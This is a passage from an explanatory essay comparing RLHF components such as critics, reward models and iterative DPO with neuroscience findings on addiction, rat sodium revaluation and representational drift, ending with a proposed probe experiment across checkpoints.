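The last column shows what happens in RLHF when the reward model overrates a response. The critic's forecast rises to 3 and stays there because the error is then zero. The drug value follows the same path for the first ten visits, since R + D is also 3. It keeps growing after that only because the error in the formula cannot fall below D. Without that floor, the drug would be equivalent to a reward that is 1 too high, and its value would also settle at 3.

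In the strict version of Redish's model, a drug keeps the prediction error at or above a floor D, so a second cue should gain value even when it is presented with a cue that already predicts the drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this in rats. The rats learned less about the second cue if they had already learned that the first one went with cocaine. Ordinary prediction errors explain this effect, called blocking, but the strict model does not. The result does not rule out that prediction fails to cancel part of the drug's signal, or that other drugs act differently. Dudhabhate and Costa write that whether unbounded errors explain addiction is still under extensive debate.

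Redish's model would not fit a critic with a frozen reward model, even if it were right about addiction. An overstated score does lasting damage, but the size of the overstatement limits that damage. The average score can keep rising during a run because the policy finds higher-scoring responses and the critic then raises its estimates, not because the value of unchanged behaviour keeps growing.

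Two methods from the section on updated reward models come closer to runaway growth. When a reward model labels its own pairs, the gap between the two scores in each pair keeps widening, but by less with each update. In iterative DPO with a moving reference model, the growth does not slow down. In the blue-sky example, each round adds 1.5 to the log odds of the better response, however likely it already is. This steady growth resembles Redish's model more than anything in the critic does, but it affects the policy's probabilities rather than a forecast of reward.

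### Revaluation without relearning

In *Instant transformation of learned repulsion into motivational "wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water into the mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deprive the rats of sodium, a state they had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the salty water since becoming sodium-deprived.

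A value learned only through TD errors would have stayed negative until the rats tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. The result fits a theory that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces to the psychologist Frederick Toates, in which a learned cue interacts with the current state of the body. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* also stresses that the value changes in animals with no chance to relearn it.

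*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* includes the bodily state in the calculation of a cue's value at the moment the cue appears. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* instead adds a drive that measures how far the body is from its ideal state. If the drive is the square of that distance and reward is the fall in drive, a squirt of salty water that raises the sodium level by 2 gives a rat at the ideal level a reward of −4, because its drive rises from 0 to 4. The same squirt lowers the drive from 9 to 1 in a rat that is 3 below the ideal, for a reward of +8.

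The rats' behaviour depends on memory as well as a changed reward. The rat must remember that the lever predicts salt, not only that the lever is bad, and apply the new reward to that memory. Dopamine's role in this is unclear. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when a particular reward loses its value, the dopamine response falls immediately. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* likewise found that dopamine neurons responded to salt according to the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce the appetite for salt.

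The standard critic in RLHF does not recompute value in this way, because it stores a single number for each partial response. In the invented GPT-4o example, changing the weights of the two signals lowered the reward for a candid reply from 0.88 to 0.61. A standard critic would keep predicting 0.88 for the start of that reply until it had trained on the new rewards.

A critic that forecasts each signal separately could apply the new weights to its two forecasts and reach 0.61 immediately. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a similar proposal, in which different dopamine neurons support several parallel value functions. But the recalculated forecast is correct only for the current policy, so both forecasts need updating once the policy starts to change under the new weights.

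The rats also changed their behaviour at once, but a new forecast does not immediately change a policy's behaviour, since only training changes the policy's probabilities. Best-of-n sampling comes closer to what the rats did, because a developer can rescore the same responses with new weights and immediately pick a different one. Similarly, if a generative reward model follows a written rubric, editing the rubric can change the next score without any new comparisons.

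Standard RLHF has no counterpart to the rats' revaluation, and in the partial counterparts above, a person has to decide that the reward should change. The rat's body detected the lack of sodium, but a frozen reward model has no equivalent signal that its scores no longer suit the responses it receives. The checks described earlier therefore rely on information from outside the model.

### Stable behaviour from changing neural codes

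Neuroscientists also use the word "drift", but with a different meaning. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, recorded the same neurons for weeks while mice ran through a virtual maze they had already mastered. The neurons' activity reflected the task on any given day. Over the weeks, many individual neurons started or stopped reflecting the task, yet the mice kept performing well.

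When a neural code keeps changing, some of the changes may not matter to the brain areas that use it. Suppose a later cell adds the activity of two neurons. If their activity changes from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, the sum is still 1. If it changes to 0.4 and 0.3 instead, the sum drops to 0.7, and the later cell must adjust to recover the old value. The review *Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) suggests that mismatches between connected brain regions could act as error signals that keep their codes consistent.

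The comparison fails for an ordinary reward model because it scores only the policy's text. If the text stays the same, a change in the policy's internal representations does not affect the score. Reward-model drift in RLHF is nearly the reverse of what Driscoll and colleagues observed, because the policy's behaviour changes while the reward model stays fixed.

The comparison works better for components that read the policy's hidden states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as often being a value head attached to the policy model. If the two share parameters, each policy update can change the representation that the value head uses to make predictions. R2M's reward model has the same problem, because it receives hidden states from a policy that is still training. Both components can adjust to these changes because they also keep training, whereas a value head trained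 once and then frozen could not. Rule and colleagues suggest that brain regions adjust in a similar way.

R2M's experiments do not show how serious the problem is. The untrained variant did badly, but its added layer had never been trained to use the hidden states, so it could have failed even if those states had not drifted.

Xu and colleagues found weak evidence that the code is fairly stable. They compared the value neurons of two models that different developers had trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and found that the neurons' positions overlapped more than chance would explain. However, they fitted a separate probe to each model. Two probes can use the same coordinates but combine them differently, so the overlap does not show that a probe from one model would work on the other.

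A direct test would be to fit a probe to an early checkpoint, freeze it and apply it to a late checkpoint of the same run. Both checkpoints would process the same partial solutions, which removes any effect of changes in the text. The late policy may have a different chance of completing each solution correctly, so the experimenter would have to measure that chance at both checkpoints by sampling completions. If the probe's error grew even on solutions where the chance of success had stayed the same, the cause would be a change in the policy's internal representations.
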